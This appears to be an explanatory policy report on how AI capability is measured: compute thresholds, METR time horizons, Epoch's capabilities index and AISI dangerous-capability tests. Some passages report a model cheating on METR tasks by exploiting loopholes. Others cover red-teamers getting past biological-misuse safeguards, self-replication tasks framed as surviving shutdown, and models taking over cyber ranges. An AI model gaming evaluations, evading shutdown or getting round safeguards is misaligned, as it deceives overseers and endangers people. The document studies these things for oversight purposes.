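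Erben and colleagues report that training compute is a rough guide to a model's average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on a particular one. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by training it on well-chosen synthetic examples, using about 2% of its original training compute.

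Loss also has no value that corresponds to superintelligence. Scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next token, and *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time did this better than people.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, a result that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A model as capable as those the American threshold was meant to cover would then only slightly exceed the European threshold.

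Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which this compute halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the growing length of the tasks that models complete. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

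| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Compute needed two years later for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 models | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5 times | 8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2 to 50 times | 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 3 × 10^22 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The study of 231 models measures how well models predict text and largely leaves out later training. MIRI's figure tracks the model that reaches a given level with the least compute. Other models may have reached that level already, in which case its developers can copy methods and train on rivals' outputs. The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) obtained rates from 2 to 400 by directly comparing individual models, a method it describes as quite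 unreliable.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent yearly progress may therefore come from applying a few old ideas at larger scale, which would help large developers more than small ones. Much of the rest may come from better data.

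Some researchers adjust the measure by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency, and call the product "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds the result down to about tenfold growth a year. The idea is sensible, but an inspector can count only the physical compute, and nobody knows the efficiency gain. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves at a rate within Ho's interval, effective compute grows by a factor of between 100 and 62,500 over two years.

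Training also becomes easier to hide as the compute it requires falls. A chip like Meta's, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 chips a year. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, 80 chips would be enough after two years. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

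### Capability that comes from elsewhere

The 6ND rule works best for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later phase in which they reward it for good answers. A law can include those operations in the total, as the European guidelines do, but an operation in one phase may add far more to a model's ability than an operation in the other.

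Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If post-training started at 1 unit of compute and pretraining at 100, tripling them added 2 and 200 units respectively, so each operation added to post-training improved the model at least 100 times as much. Total compute was a poor guide to a model's capability while this advantage lasted, but it can't last long because post-training soon takes up a large share of the total.

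Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can make a model more capable than its own training compute suggests. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the teacher's training toward the student's total. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 9 × 10^24 to distill a student, including generating the teacher's outputs, and the student would stay under the European threshold.

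Outsiders can also modify a model after its release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The improvement to the small mathematics model used about 2%.

A user can get more out of the same model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or work alongside copies of itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might not benefit from 100,000 times its normal computation. Regulators could try to count this computation too, but then a model's legal status would depend on how somebody used it, which the developer may not know when it releases the model.

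### How well compute has ranked models

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. To stay on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it performed better at coding and search. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. An agency that ranked the company's models by training compute in August 2025 would have told Congress that GPT-5 was less capable than GPT-4.5.

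Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, but it is hard to say whether compute did grow. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still that of Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 was not among the leaders on Epoch's index of overall capability. According to Epoch's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra came first with a score of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

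The explanation could be the same as for GPT-5, or the newer models could have had larger training runs that nobody outside the companies has measured. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, the model used more than twice as much compute as Grok 4, and there is no puzzle. An agency with the power to demand the figures could quickly settle the question.

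Public counts of models above each threshold are incomplete for the same reason. Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, from 12 developers, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also exceed it. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

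A fixed compute threshold therefore continues to cover old models such as the original GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and is now far behind the frontier. It also misses newer models that are more capable but took less compute to train.

### Choosing which models to examine

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an initial filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look. Most supporters of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. A filter can be useful even with many false alarms, since an examiner can clear an obsolete model quickly, but the models it misses are a more serious problem.

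Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues against relying on compute thresholds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker considers the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing, and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The experience with GPT-5 supports the first point. The criticism of hard-coded thresholds applies most strongly to a threshold that nobody revises and officials cannot override. The European rules at least let the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold.

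Revision has been slow. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it still covers models of the same ability, but examiners' limited time is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues favor raising the European threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and using it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission included a review in its 2026 priorities. In April, though, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had not committed to a change.

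The European Commission says that since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's scientific advisers have also worked on a threshold that doesn't depend on compute. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several benchmarks and updating the method every six months.

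To turn compute into a distance from superintelligence, an agency would need to know how many operations superintelligence takes. Nobody knows that number, and better methods keep reducing it at a rate that experts can't estimate to within a factor of ten. An agency can still use compute to decide which models to examine, months before they are finished. A moving threshold would work better for this than a fixed one. Erben and colleagues suggest a tenth of the largest known run, which today would be about 5 × 10^25 operations. They would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, since either the declaration is wrong or the developer has found a better method. To notice such a model, an agency has to measure performance directly.

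## Benchmark scores and trend lines

The usual way to measure performance directly is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Models approach full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and after that its scores no longer separate good models from better ones. An agency that reported every year would soon have to compare scores from different tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, addresses this problem by converting test results into hours of human work, and Epoch AI does so by combining many benchmarks into one index. Both methods produce trend lines, which people extend to predict when much more powerful AI will arrive.

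### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks and later expanded the set to 228. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded.

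METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When too few people succeed or nobody has tried the task, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of the task lengths were estimated this way.

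METR then connects the model to software tools, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Staff check the results for cheating and for attempts that failed only because they ran out of computing budget. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

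ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how much its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). If a is 2.8 and b is 0.7, with t in hours, the horizon is 2⁴, or 16 hours. The same curve gives the model a 94% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 64-hour tasks. Its chance is 80% on tasks of about four hours, so a user who needs that reliability would have to assign tasks much shorter than the 16-hour horizon.

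GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success was not 50% on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

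### The latest horizons

Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, reached about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the current figure is about one work week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

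The growth has been roughly exponential. In January 2026 METR put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for recent models.

These estimates of individual horizons are highly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. *METR Benchmarking* also reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By February 2026 METR described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

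METR responded in November with a set of tasks that includes some it estimates would take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive because one attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a professional's salary, so an agency using this method would have to rely more and more on estimates.

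Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026 METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the curve's shape and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A fairly small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger gain. Both increases are tenfold, so they look the same on METR's chart.

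The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than recorded, and the true doubling time would be different.

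### Extending the line to a month of work

Suppose a committee asks when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work, or about 167 hours. A month is log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. That would take 14 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and 24 months if it doubled every seven. A month is only log₂(167 ÷ 40) = 2.1 doublings from the current figure of a 40-hour work week.

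| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |

An error in the starting point shifts every target date by the same limited amount. If 40 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, each target comes 1.2 doublings later, which is about four months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant targets. The two rates in the table give dates seven months apart for a work-month, but more than two and a half years apart for ten work-years.

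The growth may not stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months. A simple model shows why this could happen. If an AI agent has a 1.7% chance of ruining its work in each hour's worth of a task, it finishes half of its 40-hour tasks. Cutting that chance to 0.4% extends the horizon to a month of work. An agent that learned to notice and repair nearly all its mistakes would have a very long horizon, even if its ideas were no better.

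None of the targets in the table is superintelligence. A model with a one-month horizon would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a contractor a month, and many contractors can do such tasks. A system with a ten-year horizon would probably outdo any single engineer, if only because it worked faster, but it could still be poor at law or diplomacy. METR's scale, like others based on human ability, also stops at about the point where superintelligence begins, because it rates tasks by how long they take people and so cannot rate a problem that no person could solve.

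Horizons differ greatly between fields. In January 2026 METR reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes in visual computer use. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take another 19 to 24 months to reach 40 hours in visual computer use. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

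### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI covers more ground with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

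where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody knows A, D or s in advance, so a computer starts with guesses for every model and benchmark, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions come as close as possible to the real results.

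This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a hard one. If s is 1 for both, the model is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and three units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are four units apart. An older model that was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 27% is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73% is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which puts it six units ahead of the older model.

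Real scores follow the same pattern. Epoch AI gives one version of GPT-5 mini an ability of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock American high-school mathematics competition, but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. As models improve, the easy benchmark stops being informative but the hard one still measures progress, so the index can keep rising after any single benchmark is saturated, as long as people keep writing harder ones.

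An ECI score has no meaning outside the index, because adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 therefore doesn't mean it is 4% more capable than a model scoring 160, and no score on the scale marks human level or superintelligence. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off. METR's hours are easy to interpret but limit the measure to tasks that people can be timed on. Epoch's index can include many more benchmarks because it doesn't have that limit.

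### Whether progress sped up in 2026

A legislator will want to know how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is increasing, because a trend line that bends upward reaches any target sooner. In 2026, results on whether the pace was increasing differed. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed progress moving to a higher trend line with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no speedup as of August.

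Anthropic used its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, then compared their slopes.

The result of such a comparison can depend heavily on where the lines meet. Suppose scores had been rising by one point a month, and the newest model scores six points above the old line. If the bend is two months before that model, scores have risen by eight points in two months, or four times the old rate. If the bend is eight months before, they have risen by 14 points in eight months, only 1.75 times the old rate. With only a few models after the bend, the data may not show which date is right.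 Epoch AI considered a wider range of shapes in its own analysis, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic curve and an exponential.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted because of its hacking ability, was well ahead of the earlier trend. It also gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic may work harder to improve on its internal benchmarks than on Epoch's, which would inflate its version of the index. Mythos Preview also seems to belong to a new, larger class of model, so part of the jump may have come from a one-time increase in compute. In that case, the next models would improve at closer to the old pace.

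METR's time horizons don't settle whether growth sped up in 2026. Cotra calculated in January that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the figure reported in November is about twice that. But the faster growth had already begun after 2024. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend at 50% success, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

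The strongest evidence for a speedup comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an investigation in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The pace of Anthropic's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled since October 2025. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

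These findings may be compatible. One company can speed up while the best model from any company improves at the same rate as before, particularly if that company started behind and then moved ahead. Epoch's result is also from August, while METR's investigation covers October. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that the whole industry did. To determine whether the industry sped up, an agency would need several companies' internal test results on the same tasks.

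### Cheating and contamination

Models sometimes get high scores by cheating. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is far outside the range METR considers reliable. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, so the choice of how to score cheating made as much difference as 16 months of progress at the recent rate.

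It is not obvious how to score an attempt in which a model exploits a loophole. The model has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without the loophole, so counting the attempt as a failure could make the model look weaker than it is. An agency would have to publish its scoring rule with the result, and preferably the results under other rules too.

The main defense against contamination, the leak of test answers into training data, is to keep the test private. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks, and it requires companies that run open models for its tests to keep no copy of the data.

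A company can train for a benchmark even when the tasks are secret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, and that the topics of the tasks were public. A company that trained its model on similar topics could raise the model's time horizon considerably, even without meaning to. The model would be better at those tasks, but the gain would be weaker evidence of its other abilities than it seemed, because people who read a trend line treat each point as a sample of general ability.

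### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR warns that its horizons are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a professional for a day. METR also rated its original tasks for messiness, meaning the features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model of early 2025 succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks.

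Companies have begun to publish data on how AI performs in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes on real work.

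Naam overstates the case in calling the charts wrong, since METR never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary office work. Some real tasks may also be impossible, which is a weakness in the comparison that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests at a company are too vague to fulfill or depend on a file that doesn't exist, no system can succeed at 80% of them. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. If it stayed constant at 33 times, performance on real work would be about 18 months behind performance on clean tasks, at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will grow too.

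Much real work also depends on judgment, so METR included some judgment tasks in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. If so, a trend line based on checkable tasks tracks the abilities that improve fastest, and extending it to all cognitive work will give dates that are too early.

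### One right answer and consistent right answers

Most benchmarks give a model credit for a correct answer on a single try, but many uses require the model to be right nearly every time. METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the results.

Even rare errors add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each error independent of the others, has about an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right and a 22% chance of getting 50 in a row right. A model that rarely fails on a single question will therefore probably fail often if a company lets it run unattended for a week, unless it catches its own errors.

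An agency should decide whether to measure a model's reliability or its best performance based on the danger it is assessing. A model that gets 3% of easy questions wrong is a poor choice to run a power station. But an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so the agency should measure best performance when the danger is an attack.

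## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some governments already run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a frontier model at its best can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a defended network or guiding an amateur through work with a dangerous virus. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside a government department, has run such tests since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on its research on more than 30 systems. The tests were designed to find dangers rather than to measure the distance to superintelligence, but an agency that had to report on that distance would have many such results available.

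### From a threat to a decision

Testers begin with a threat scenario, a description of who might do what harm and how a model would help. Suppose an agency fears that a criminal gang with no skilled hackers could use a model to shut down a hospital. The model would have to do nearly all the technical work, and the gang couldn't correct its mistakes. The agency would need a different test for a hostile intelligence service, because the service already has skilled hackers and would mostly use the model to speed up their work.

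The agency then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes a serious possibility. For the hospital, the threshold might be that the AI system takes over the whole network without human help in at least one out of ten attempts.

Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they use substitute tasks, which may cover only part of an attack. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a benchmark called ExploitBench. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a working attack. A model could do well at this and still be bad at finding vulnerabilities. Testers also sometimes deliberately make tasks easier than a real attack. A model that fails an easier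 task would probably fail at the real attack too, but passing doesn't show that it would succeed.

Next, the testers choose the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that bring out the model's best work, a step called elicitation. They also need a human baseline, because a score of 60% could be poor or excellent depending on how people do on the same test. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, from novice to expert with at least ten years in the field.

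Finally, a decision rule connects each possible result to an action. The agency might decide that if the model takes over the network even once in 30 attempts, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release. It should set the rule before the test, because a company with a launch date will have an incentive to argue that a particular success didn't count. Publishing the rule would let outsiders check that the agency had followed it. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in 2026 but decided not to publish it, *AISN #79* reported in August (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). People outside the government therefore can't tell which results it would treat as alarming.

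### Four ways to run the test

Question sets are the simplest design. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher on the biology set than these experts, or about 61%. These scores are strong evidence of knowledge, but many people who know how an experiment should go can't make it work.

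Agent tasks come closer to real attacks. Testers put a model in a simulated environment, give it tools and let it work toward a goal on its own. In cybersecurity, the environment is often a cyber range, a network of computers built to imitate a target. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in and has stronger defenses than an earlier range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not whether the public versions would carry out such attacks.

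GPT-6.2 Astra completed an AISI cyber range in all 12 attempts, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's true success rate on this range is very likely above 78%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

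A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people, which matters most when the threat is an amateur. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An interval that narrow implies at least about 260 participants, if the groups were equal in size and each person wrote one set of instructions.

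A legislator can't work out from an odds ratio alone how many people would succeed. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.25, and multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. If only 1% succeeded, the same ratio would raise the rate to less than 5%. People with feasible instructions must also carry them out in a laboratory. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Diligence could explain the second finding, because a diligent person would probably both ask more questions and work more carefully.

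In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try anything they can think of. AISI's experts tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. Getting past them took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. Each model was tested only once, so part of the difference could be luck or the tester's skill. The exercise also measures safeguards more than ability. But AISI has found a general way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a model's refusal to do something is poor evidence that it can't.

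### The Frontier AI Trends Report by domain

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its main results show how much the models had improved in two or three years.

| Domain | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |
| Advice on failed laboratory work | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
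| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Software tasks that take people an hour or more | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |

The table shows steeper gains in autonomy than in knowledge. Self-replication here means a model copying itself to other computers, which it would need to do to survive an attempt to shut it down. The best models could complete simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later steps, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

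By late 2024 the models were writing usable instructions for biology experiments, and by mid-2025 they gave better advice than experts on laboratory problems shown in photographs. They could also look up the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but often failed to put them in the right order.

AISI also tested persuasion by measuring people's political attitudes before and after conversations with models. Larger models shifted attitudes more, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it larger. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

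Parts of the report soon went out of date. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. In 2026 AISI found that this length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends. The gap between closed models and those anyone can download also shrank. For most of 2025, the leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. For two more recent downloadable models, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. An agency that found a new hacking ability in a closed model might therefore have only about half a year before a downloadable model had the same ability.

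### Why failures prove less than successes

The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the Trends report gives a picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". It is much easier to establish what a system can do than what it cannot. If a model takes over a network in a fair test, it is able to take over that network, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or may have had poor tools, too small a budget or too few attempts.

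Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts in the hospital test. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^30.

Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. With 95% confidence, the success rate is below about 10%, which was the agency's threshold. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task. If all ten fail, the success rate on that task could still be as high as 26%, at the same confidence level.

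A bound of 10% is not very reassuring. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time, so testers would often mistake it for harmless. Yet in 100 attempts it would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the defenders noticed the early failures and reacted. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. That would cost $15,000 at $50 an attempt, the cost of the fastest run on Zero Energy, so money is often not the obstacle, though it might be for a controlled trial with human volunteers.

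More attempts can't fix a bad setup, because the bound applies only to the model as the testers ran it. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. A tester using the unimproved setup with that smaller budget would have stopped the model well before it reached 25%.

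Outside developers sometimes achieve larger gains. In late 2024, their best setups for SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, had an average success rate almost 40% higher than that of the best models with only basic tools. The gap later narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether newer models need less help or SWE-bench had become too easy to show the difference. AISI also warns that its results may understate what models can do, because it often can't train them further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build custom tools.

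A finding that AI models can't do something can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 AISI reported that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks and rarely completed the second or third of nine steps on one of its cyber ranges. Within a year, two models had completed its hardest range from start to finish.

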